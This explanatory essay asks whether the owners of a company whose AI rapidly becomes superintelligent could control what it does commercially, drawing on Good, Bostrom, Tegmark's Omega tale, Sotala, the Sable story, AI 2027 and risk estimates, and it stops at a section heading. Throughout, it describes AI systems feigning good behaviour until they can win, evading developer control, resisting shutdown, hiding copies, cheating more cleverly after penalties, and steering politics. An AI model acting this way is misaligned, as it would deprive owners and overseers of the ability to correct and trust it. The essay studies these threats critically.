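# If one developer's AI rapidly became superintelligent, could its owners control what it does commercially?

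## The scenario and the terms used to discuss it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Mathematicians and philosophers have written about such systems since the 1960s, mostly to ask what one would mean for humanity as a whole. Suppose one company builds an AI system that very quickly becomes superintelligent, and the company uses it to earn money. Could the company's owners control what the system does commercially?

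The developer is the company that builds and runs the system. Its owners are the people and bodies with legal rights over the company: founders, shareholders, and sometimes a foundation or trust with a controlling stake. Managers are a separate group, though a founder may well belong to both. Some writers expect the owners to lose control to the system. Others expect them to keep control and find that almost as alarming, because the owners of an obedient superintelligence could become more powerful than their own governments. Still others doubt that any single firm would get far enough ahead for either to happen.

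### Two kinds of control

Control of the system is the ability to see what the AI does and to direct, correct and stop it. Control of the company is the legal and practical power to decide what the developer does with the AI and with the money it earns. The owners need both to control what the AI does commercially. A founder might hold every voting share in a company whose AI nobody can direct, or a handful of engineers might use a perfectly obedient AI for their own ends without the shareholders' knowledge.

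The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of this field's vocabulary, draws a similar distinction. He starts from what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, whose interests may differ. *Superintelligence* (2020), a set of reading notes that shares the book's title, summarizes the two cases in his ninth chapter. In one, the principal hires a human agent, which happens in business all the time. In the other, the principal puts a superintelligent system to work. The two cases call for different remedies. Owners can sue or fire a disloyal manager, or send in an auditor who is at least as clever as the manager. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for an agent that outthinks the auditor.

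### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that an AI might improve very quickly goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1962) argued that early progress would depend largely on budget. He thought that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with that of a baby by spending many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton by spending a little more still. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good expected science to develop explosively at that point, and he thought that such machines, if properly motivated, could also offer useful political and economic suggestions.

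Three years later, Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depended on building such a machine early. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes in full the passage that made the paper famous. In it, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine is therefore the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

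Good's ultraintelligent machine is roughly what later writers call a superintelligence, and "intelligence explosion" has come to mean a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The definition does not establish whether such a loop would occur or how strong it would be. A machine might design a slightly better machine for which the next improvement is ten times harder, and so on until progress stalls. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, writes in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that the intelligence explosion hypothesis requires a system that can keep improving its own intelligence without rapidly diminishing returns.

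Good's proviso about docility makes human control depend on help from the machine itself. He did not expect people to understand its descendants well, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles. He also writes "us" without specifying who that is. A machine that takes orders only from the developer's chief executive would be docile from the chief executive's point of view, but the shareholders and everyone else might disagree.

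### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and he sorts takeoffs by the clock. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to his fourth chapter, gives the ranges: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind the ranges is a ratio:

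rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimization power to rise once AI reaches human level, first because the system would attract interest and investment, and later because it would do more and more of the work itself. The crossover is his term for the point at which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement.

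Most technologies are far from that point, as the reading-group guide illustrates with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If its staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is negligible. If Google's products did nearly everything for its employees, including organising their thoughts, the same 10 percent gain might make them close to 10 percent more productive, and the loop would begin to matter.

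Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely, but he does not rule out a slow one. The guide presents his reasoning as a chain of premises and rejects the argument. According to the guide, the most controversial premise is that a high ratio of effort to difficulty before crossover either produces explosive growth by itself or means that crossover is close.

The meaning of "fast" varies in this literature. Luuk quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describing self-improvement that reaches superintelligence in "weeks or less", and Luuk's own "fast" ranges from minutes to a couple of weeks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by the machine's intelligence. By his definition, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents alongside Bostrom's, a takeoff is slow if world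 output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented upheaval. Someone who predicts one may therefore agree with someone who predicts a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

A takeoff can also be fast by one definition and slow by the other, which matters a good deal for owners. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) stresses that takeoff speed in Bostrom's sense measures change in the system's intelligence, not in the world around it. Sarma infers that a fast takeoff would be less disruptive than a slow one, because a smarter system would carry out its changes more carefully. He assumes the system is correctly designed, though, and whether the owners would have such a system is a large part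 of what is in dispute. The 2026 review concludes, more pessimistically, that if capability advances rapidly inside a laboratory while the wider economy barely changes, outsiders will see little of that progress until the developer decides to deploy the system.

A fast takeoff is alarming mainly because of the lead it might give. Bostrom calls a sufficient lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) narrows this to having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. In the comments on Katja Grace's post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men as historical examples, and others replied that disease and many local rebels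 had helped the Spaniards. The same participant also suggested the American atomic monopoly of 1945, but another doubted that a few bombs would have beaten a country that had just survived the loss of much of its army and industry.

Neither example involves a company. One benchmark in that discussion was that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

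Writers disagree about how much the advantage depends on speed. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) interprets Bostrom as arguing that an intelligence explosion would probably yield a decisive strategic advantage, which would then determine the world's fate. It objects that he never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) uses historical analogies to argue that a gradual takeoff might be enough. Recent writers often have states in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, and Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on the AI 2027 scenario, compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly.

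The sources differ on who holds the advantage, which matters to an owner. In the critique, the intelligent system itself holds it, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* refers to a "lead actor", which would be whoever commands the system.

### The Tale of the Omega Team

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a short story, "The Tale of the Omega Team", which the magazine Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. Tegmark closes by asking readers whether anything remotely like it could occur. Although the story is fiction, it is a good reference case because he describes the finances in unusual detail.

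The Omegas are researchers inside a larger AI company. The chief executive hand-picked them, and most of their colleagues consider them dreamers. They have focused on making their system, Prometheus, extraordinary at programming AI systems, because they accept Good's argument and expect the other skills to follow. At nine on a Friday morning they start it up on a computer cluster with no Internet connection. It is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster. By ten it has finished its first redesign of itself. At two in the afternoon, version 5.0 beats every benchmark they have, and by nightfall they decide it is ready to earn money.

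The team's first market is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks such as transcribing audio. Version 10.0 can do about half the task categories acceptably. It writes a narrow program for each category, and the team runs these programs on rented Amazon computers under accounts in fictitious names. The tasks earn more than two dollars for every dollar spent on cloud computing. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the team reinvests the money at once.

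The arithmetic is correct. Money that doubles every eight hours grows eightfold each day, or a little over 9 percent an hour. Tegmark compares this with an ordinary investor, who might be pleased with 9 percent a year. By Sunday the team is making about $1 million a day. To get there from Friday night at that rate, they would have needed to start with only about $15,000 to $30,000.

The growth stops there because the team has begun to exhaust the supply of tasks and cannot earn more without drawing attention. It had to stop at some point, since a million dollars doubling every eight hours would pass $100 trillion, more than the whole world produced in 2017, in under nine days. Prometheus is still getting smarter on Sunday, but people are not willing to pay for more transcriptions.

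So the team needs a bigger market, and computer games seem the best option. One hit game, *Skyrim*, grossed over $400 million in its first week in 2011. The Omegas reckon Prometheus could produce something as addictive in 24 hours using $1 million of computing. If the game then brought in $250 million in a week, they would have doubled their money eight times in eight days, a return of about 3 percent an hour. By producing a range of new games every day, they expect to earn $10 billion before long.

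A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks them out of it, and her objection shapes the rest of the plot. Nobody knows how Prometheus's goals will change as it rewrites itself, and the team can't fully understand the complicated programs it writes, so running one on a machine connected to the Internet could let Prometheus escape. The team could contain this risk with the transcription programs because each job took in one audio file and produced one text document, and they wiped the memory afterward. A game can't run under such restrictions because it needs the full hardware of the player's computer. The same reasoning rules out other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

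That leaves products that are valuable, purely digital and easy for a person to understand. The Omegas choose films and series, starting with animation to avoid awkward questions about who the actors are. On Sunday night they watch the first film, which used most of that day's $1 million. They laugh, some of them cry a little, and they forget that an AI made it. Tegmark means this to show how good the film is, but these same viewers are supposed to make films a safe product by inspecting them.

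The media site opens the following Friday, with the first episode of each series free and the rest at 49 cents each. Within a month it takes in $10 million a day, the equivalent of about 20 million episodes at full price. After three months it takes in over $100 million a day, or more than $36 billion a year, and begins to rival Disney and Time Warner.

| Venture | What happens to the money | Doubling time | Growth per hour |
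|---|---|---|---|
| Paid online tasks | Each dollar returns two after about eight hours | 8 hours | about 9% |
| Computer games (planned, then dropped) | $1 million becomes $250 million in eight days | about 1 day | about 3% |
| Films and series, months one to three | Daily revenue goes from $10 million to $100 million | about 18 days | under 0.2% |

The last row measures revenue growth and the first two measure return on capital, so the comparison is loose, and the figures for games are only the team's hopes. Still, the fall is steep. It comes partly from selling to human audiences, who need time to hear about a product, and partly from the team's caution. The team can control what it can check, but it can check only simple things, and the most lucrative products are complicated. That is why it didn't sell the games, though a less careful competitor would have.

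In the second half of the story, the Omegas turn their money into other kinds of power. Shell companies with no visible link to them own the media business, its supposed film suppliers and a chain of large data centres. Prometheus designed the data centres, whose staff believe they are running ordinary cloud services. For safety, the team again holds back, refusing to build robotic factories that Prometheus could operate directly. Instead it hires scientists and engineers at several sites and gives them Prometheus's research reports, presented as the work of colleagues elsewhere. Within two years the Omegas are making far better computer hardware than anyone else has, and they use it only to upgrade Prometheus.

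Tegmark knows that research normally takes years of trial and error, so he supposes that Prometheus has already worked out the next steps and that the only limit is how fast people can learn to build things. Luuk thinks intelligence cannot remove the delay, because someone still has to run the physical tests. In his simulations, a system that always picked the most productive available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one. Most of that gap comes from his assumption that each physical test takes a hundred times as long. The simulation does show that Prometheus could escape the delay only by knowing the answers without testing them, which would require more knowledge, not just better reasoning.

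New firms around the world then sell batteries, solar panels, superconducting wire, cancer drugs and robots. Over the years, the robots replace most workers in industries from mining to retail. Lawyers hide that the Omegas control all these firms. The firms spend heavily on community projects, often hiring people they put out of work, and donate generously to local politicians. Within a year of the launch, the media empire has added free news channels, designed to lose money and win trust. After two years, once viewers trust them, the channels turn to persuasion, as do online courses tailored to each viewer. Prometheus picks promising candidates for office and works to get them elected. The candidates campaign for tax cuts, smaller government, free trade and open borders, most of which weakens states. Eventually a charitable alliance that the companies fund has a larger budget than all governments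 combined and does most of their work. Coups or uprisings remove the few dictators who resist.

In the story, Prometheus goes from slightly worse than its makers at programming AI to much better in a single day, but it takes months to build a business empire and several years to take over the world. The story is close to the case the 2026 review describes, where capability runs far ahead of anything outsiders can see. Because the later stages are slower, people outside the team have time to notice and respond for most of the story, but they never do so effectively.

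### What the story takes for granted

Tegmark's scenario requires several things to go right for the Omegas. On the first day, their system has to be able to rebuild itself in hours, since everything else depends on this. They also have to attract hundreds of millions of customers within three months.

The scenario also depends on extensive secrecy. The chief executive warns his team that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal their code. Yet no bank, tax office or intelligence service traces the money, and none of the lawyers talks. In the discussion of decisive strategic advantage, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have many of its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. The Omegas avoid confiscation only because nobody who could seize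 their assets knows they exist.

The team goes ahead because its members are convinced that if they don't, someone less idealistic will, which implies that other groups are close behind. Yet no rival appears in the years that follow, even though the rest of the world has by then seen the tech boom and heard speculation that the media company has strong AI. Grace raised a related difficulty in 2014, arguing that before crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Prometheus had not redesigned itself before nine o'clock on Friday, so by her reasoning other projects should have been at a similar level.

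The scenario also requires Prometheus to be obedient, and the story gives no reason why it would be. The Omegas fear that it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than the ones they intended, so they cut it off from the Internet. But they follow its growth plan, build the data centres it designs and take its advice on whom to bribe. Isolation may keep the software from spreading, but it doesn't help the team judge whether a plan serves their purposes or the system's. Within months, Prometheus is so much more capable than they are that they treat it as an oracle.

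The remaining assumption concerns the owners, who are oddly absent. The Omegas are employees. Their early profits mean they no longer have to ask the chief financial officer for money, and their later earnings go into companies they control. Tegmark never says who holds the shares of the original company. If it has outside shareholders, they have lost control of the company's most valuable asset to their own staff, even though the system did everything its operators told it to. Most of the new companies stay off the stock market, and the stated reason is that profit-seeking shareholders would block spending on community projects. Nobody on the team defects, asks for a larger share or falls out with the chief executive, even once they are running the planet, and Tegmark's last question about them is what specifically they planned to do with the planet.

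## The view that the system escapes its owners' control

Tegmark never explains why Prometheus obeys the Omegas, and several writers think that by default it wouldn't. They include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls their position the extinction doctrine and contrasts it with the view that the first developer of superintelligence will dominate everyone else. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about whether anyone will know how to control the result.

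These writers worry mostly about the survival of humanity and treat a company's loss of its most valuable asset as minor. But the company's loss requires fewer assumptions, because the owners would lose a system that escaped their control even if it never harmed anyone.

### The argument

Applied to a company that earns money with a superintelligence, the case has five premises:

1. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developer intended.
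2. Money, computing power and continued operation help a system achieve almost any goal.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals does best by behaving well until nobody can stop it.
4. Owners cannot judge plans that are beyond their understanding.
5. Commercial success therefore looks like safety, and it also adds to the system's resources.

If all five hold, the owners lose control without noticing. They find out when they try to overrule the system and fail.

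Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous collection of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals into code, and nobody can yet read the resulting goals off the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted. They compare training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraceptives and artificial sweeteners. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) thinks this could lead an agent to pursue goals that merely coincided with reward during training, and to undermine human control and hide its actions in the process.

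An AI trained to raise profits might end up aiming at a high number in the accounts, or at the approval of whoever reads them. The developer can write down the principles it wants and train the system on them. But *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer cannot check whether the training worked.

The second premise is Bostrom's thesis of convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help achieve almost any other goal. His examples include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals from being altered, becoming smarter and acquiring resources. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems and one whose only goal is to sell films would both do better with more compute (chips and data-centre capacity), and neither could do much after being shut down. Both would therefore have reason to acquire compute and avoid shutdown, even if they did not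 resent their owners or fear death. An AI that kept accumulating money would attract attention in most settings, but a company would expect its AI to do this.

Bostrom calls the next step the treacherous turn. Suppose a weak system has goals its developer would dislike. The developer will retrain it or switch it off if it acts on them openly, but it will get more responsibility and resources if it cooperates. A system clever enough to see this behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Bostrom imagines a future in which driverless vehicles and military drones have accidents, investigators blame the software's poor judgement, and smarter versions have fewer accidents. After some decades, everyone has concluded from a great deal of data that smarter AI is safer, but this is wrong for the first system smart enough to behave well as a strategy.

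Aguirre's *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that such control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable. One reason is that control is adversarial, and the system would be faster and better at strategy than its owners. Another is that even a perfectly well-meaning system would think too fast and too deeply for its owners' approval to mean much. If it thought fifty times as fast as a person, it would do almost a year of thinking between weekly board meetings, and the board would have perhaps an afternoon to review the results.

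Suppose the system earns ten billion dollars in its first year and never disobeys. Its owners could not tell from this record whether it was aligned or was misaligned and waiting for a chance to disobey. They would have a strong incentive to believe it was aligned. If they then spent the money on more data centres to run it, they could be giving a misaligned system more computing power.

### Owners may loosen the restrictions themselves

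The researcher Kaj Sotala thinks an AI's owners may give up control of it voluntarily. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) examines many separate routes to an AI catastrophe, which are disjunctive in that any one of them is enough, so blocking one does not make the world safe. On some routes the AI leaves its confinement against its makers' wishes, and on others they let it go. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) raises the possibility that they put it in control of a major corporation, free to use the corporation's resources as it likes.

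Criminals or people with unusual philosophical convictions might set an AI free, but the most relevant motive here is profit. In an earlier version of the argument, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala observes that confinement works only if the system's builders want to keep it confined, and that one group's caution may achieve little if another group later frees its own AI. He describes two ways a company can give a system more authority. It can let an existing system make more decisions, or it can upgrade the system to take over employees' work, which also removes the employees who might have noticed something wrong.

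A company might require a person to approve each investment its superintelligence picks, even though the system is right nearly every time and each approval takes a day. If a rival drops its approvals and begins to win deals, the company could let its own system make small investments alone, then larger ones. At every step the board could point to the system's excellent record, and nobody would have broken a rule. The Omegas resisted a similar temptation when they gave up the games market, but they had no visible competitor. Sotala also considers a system that stays confined but still ends up in control, because the people who should check its advice no longer have the time or confidence to disagree with it.

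Aguirre generalises the point. An ordinary tool gives power to whoever holds it, but in a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, he predicts that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will bestow less power and absorb more. A chief executive who follows the system's recommendation on every question has, in a sense, extraordinary abilities at her disposal, but her own role is reduced to approving its decisions. Aguirre concludes that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating, because the winner would not possess what it had raced for. His essay *Keep the Future Human* predicts that people will "lose (or cede)" control to AI, and "cede" matches Sotala's point that people may hand control over themselves.

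By December 2026 people were actively debating this. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that many opponents of handing the future to AI had realised that very strong forces would push towards a handover, even with an aligned superintelligence.

Unlike the treacherous turn, Sotala's version does not require the system to deceive anyone or to be much cleverer than its owners, as long as it is faster and cheaper. It also proves less, because owners who delegate a decision can take it back unless the system resists or the business can no longer run without it. A company that has dismissed the people who once did the work could become that dependent quite early, even if the system has no tendency to resist.

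### Sable

The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a story about a company called Galvanic. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts that Galvanic has just finished training Sable, an advanced reasoning model that has a long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a video version of the story left out both features because the video's makers thought more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create a dangerous situation.

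In the story, Galvanic runs Sable on a very large cluster to work on hard mathematical problems. During the run, Sable's reasoning leads it to aims its makers never intended and to ways of protecting those aims from further training. Galvanic believes the model is a success and deploys it. Copies of Sable later operate outside the company, paying for computing power with money they raise online, partly by theft. Galvanic's owners can see the income from the copies they know about, but nothing in it shows that the others exist. Later, an engineered disease leaves people dependent on AI for treatment and labour, and they voluntarily hand over more and more machinery until Sable no longer needs them.

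The story moves more slowly, and its company is more careful, than the book's argument requires. Galvanic uses AI supervisors and honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave where the developer can catch it. On the book's website, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that a reckless company would have made Sable's success seem to come from the writers' cynicism. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* adds that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have skipped most of the plot.

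That answers the criticism that Yudkowsky and Soares made things easy for the AI, but they still decide which precautions fail. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they present the story as just an example and concede that nobody can know what would happen. The story still makes it easier to see how a careful company could be financially healthy without knowing what its product was doing.

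### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027* is a forecast by five authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that the median outcome for such a forecast is "being totally humiliated". In the forecast, a fictional company called OpenBrain sells AI agents to the public and to the Department of Defense, and builds the world's largest data centres. It keeps its best system, Agent-2, for its own research instead of selling it, which triples the pace at which it improves its algorithms.

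In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, only a few groups know what Agent-2 can do: the immediate team, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and many Chinese spies. OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because it is basically the only body that could stop the company, and it would be unhappy to find out another way. Outside shareholders are not told, so most of the company's owners know less about its main asset than the spies do.

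By the autumn of 2027, a successor called Agent-4 does research faster than the staff can follow. Its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain intended, and it evades its makers' control. Researchers find worrying but ambiguous evidence of this, an employee leaks it, and the government joins the company's leaders on an oversight committee. With China's leading developer only months behind, the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits into two branches based on that decision.

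In the race ending, the committee keeps going. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 is so useful to the company and the government that they give it more and more authority, and it oversees a boom in robot factories. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that both governments mistake for a peace agreement. A shareholder watching only the economic figures would see nothing but good news until shortly before the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030.

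In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and confirms that it has been deceiving them. They shut it down, return to an older model and build new systems whose reasoning people can read. To keep its lead over China, the government pools the computing power of American companies under OpenBrain. The new systems also become superintelligent, but they obey. Humanity survives and grows very rich, and a small committee of executives and officials holds more power than any previous government.

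The endings differ because of one decision, which a divided committee makes on incomplete evidence and under commercial and military pressure to carry on. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their timetable was roughly a median guess and that events could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. A slower schedule would give a real committee more time to investigate and rivals more time to catch up.

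### Objections and replies

The philosopher Will MacAskill, whose review is among the critiques of the book listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, objects to the comparison with evolution. He argues that developers, unlike evolution, can choose what a system learns from, test it in thousands of artificial situations and correct it, and that a system with slightly wrong goals need not be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that small errors grow as a system gains options, just as a taste for sweetness did little harm until people could manufacture sweeteners. MacAskill is surely right that developers have far more control than evolution had, but they need to know why a system acts as it does as well as be able to shape its behavior. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting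 people control a superintelligence.

A system may also have no long-term goals. It might do each task it receives and stop, and so have no use for a stockpile of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, lists several reasons an AI that had taken over its own grading might be less dangerous than Christiano fears. One is that it might get its reward and then not care about controlling anything else. This is a good objection for a system that translates documents but a weaker one here, because the owners want the system to run a business for years, and it would do that badly if it had no concern for next year. They would probably pay for long-range planning and try to train it into the system.

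It is hard to dispute that resources are useful for almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that a system would take them from people. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to question the common premise that a powerful AI would use its power against human welfare. A system that can get what it needs by trading might do worse by stealing, since theft invites retaliation. That holds only as long as people can retaliate or have something to trade, and a superintelligence would need less from them each year. In any case, a system that bargains with its owners as an equal has already escaped their control, even if they like the terms.

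Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call the whole approach unfalsifiable. If a system misbehaves, that confirms the theory, and if it behaves well, it is biding its time. This is unfair as a point of logic, though it identifies a real difficulty. Let *p* be the owners' initial confidence that the system is aligned, and let *q* be the chance that a misaligned system would get through a year without a visible lapse. If an aligned system would certainly have a clean year, then after one the owners' confidence should be:

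p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose the owners start out 50 percent confident that the system is aligned, and it then has a clean year. Their confidence should rise to about 91 percent if *q*, the probability that a misaligned system would have a clean year, is only 10 percent, and to 67 percent if *q* is 50 percent. If a misaligned system would behave perfectly for as long as it needed to, their confidence should stay at 50 percent. Good behaviour is therefore some evidence of safety unless *q* is exactly 1, and Bostrom's argument amounts to the claim that *q* approaches 1 as systems become more capable.

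Nobody has measured how *q* changes with capability. The AI agents that took unauthorised actions in 2026 did so clumsily enough for people to catch them, which suggests that *q* is still well below 1 for current systems. But Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. In that case, each correction also raises *q*. Erdil and Kokotajlo debated a version of this question in November 2026, and one of their cruxes, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, was how much it matters that today's AIs are mostly fairly nice.

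Owners who cannot understand a plan might still be able to check its results, as people often do without following the reasoning. A patient can judge whether a drug has worked without knowing any chemistry, and an investor can read a bank balance. Such checks work best when the result arrives soon and is easy to measure. The owners would not learn from them whether a data centre that met every specification also served some other purpose.

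### How the premises combine

Suppose each of five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is about 33 percent if they are independent, but 80 percent if they must be either all true or all false. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of every premise and still disagree widely about the conclusion.

The best-known detailed estimate of this risk is in Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). Carlsmith divides the argument into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He gives a 65 percent chance that advanced planning systems become feasible by 2070, 80 percent that there are strong incentives to build them, 40 percent that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use, 65 percent that some misaligned systems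 seek power in damaging ways, 40 percent that this disempowers humanity, and 95 percent that this is a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 5 percent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Yudkowsky has long objected to this way of reasoning, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people who multiply the probabilities of many steps do not raise the later ones enough to account for the earlier steps having happened. If developers have widely deployed misaligned systems that are already seeking power, people have probably misjudged a great deal, and the remaining safeguards are probably worse than they look now. That seems right as a warning, but one step failing can also make others less likely. If systems turn out to have no lasting goals, there is no motive for a treacherous turn, and the worry about commercial success is much weaker too.

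Carlsmith's argument requires all of its steps to hold, whereas Sotala describes alternative routes, each of which adds to the total probability that owners lose control. In one of these routes, owners hand over control for profit. Nobody needs to have deceived them, so the probability of this route doesn't depend on the premises about deception.

### Estimates in late 2026

Christiano's recent estimates have attracted the most attention, partly because he had a reputation as a moderate and partly because he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. His estimates refer to different events under different conditions, but press reports have tended to treat them as interchangeable.

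| When | What he was estimating | Figure | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% in one year, 15% in three | All things considered | Christiano |
| November | AI takeover | "something like a coin flip" | Developers take the fastest and easiest route | Christiano and Wiblin |
| November | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated; significantly above 10% if developers press on at full speed | Patel |
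| November | Superintelligence within a year | About one in three | No slowdown | Patel |

He has no quantitative model behind any of these estimates and describes them as subjective opinions. His estimate for the coming year may not have risen between September and November. The November estimate, "nearer 10% than 1%", means more than 5.5 percent on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale, which many forecasters use for small probabilities, it means more than about 3.2 percent, and the September figure was already 4 percent.

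Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that his estimate of the chance that AI could speed up AI research in a sustained way did rise, from 50 percent to about two thirds in two months, though he has low confidence in the data behind it. Much of the relevant data is private. He said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results.

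His position on the board could bias him in either direction. Some commenters under his statement thought that being a director had softened his tone, though one of them still found it starker than his earlier writing. Infobae also relays Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, although Gizmodo considered it cynical to say only that.

Other estimates vary widely. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 percent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton considers 10 percent not unreasonable. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that in December 2024 Hinton gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within thirty years, so he now accepts a similar figure for a period one-third as long. Gary Marcus,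 a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, sees no credible near-term scenario for human extinction, though he expects AI to worsen cyberattacks and disinformation.

Kokotajlo told Patel that unless AI companies slow down substantially, they will probably lose control and misaligned AIs will be in charge within a couple of years. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, disagreed mainly about speed. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI research would take off by itself in the next three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent.

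None of them was asked about owners. But an AI takeover in Christiano's sense would include the owners of whichever company built the AI, so the owners' chance of losing control must be at least as high as the chance that their own system takes over. It could be much higher, because the estimates leave out cases where a company hands its business to a system and can no longer operate without it, but the rest of the world is unaffected.

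## The view that the owners keep control and gain too much power

An obedient superintelligence would do whatever the people instructing it wanted, and they might use it to gain too much power. Most writers who worry about this accept that a system could also escape human control, but they point out that even if a developer can give a system the goals it intends, someone has to choose those goals. In a company, that would probably be a handful of people, who may not be the shareholders.

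### Power without helpers

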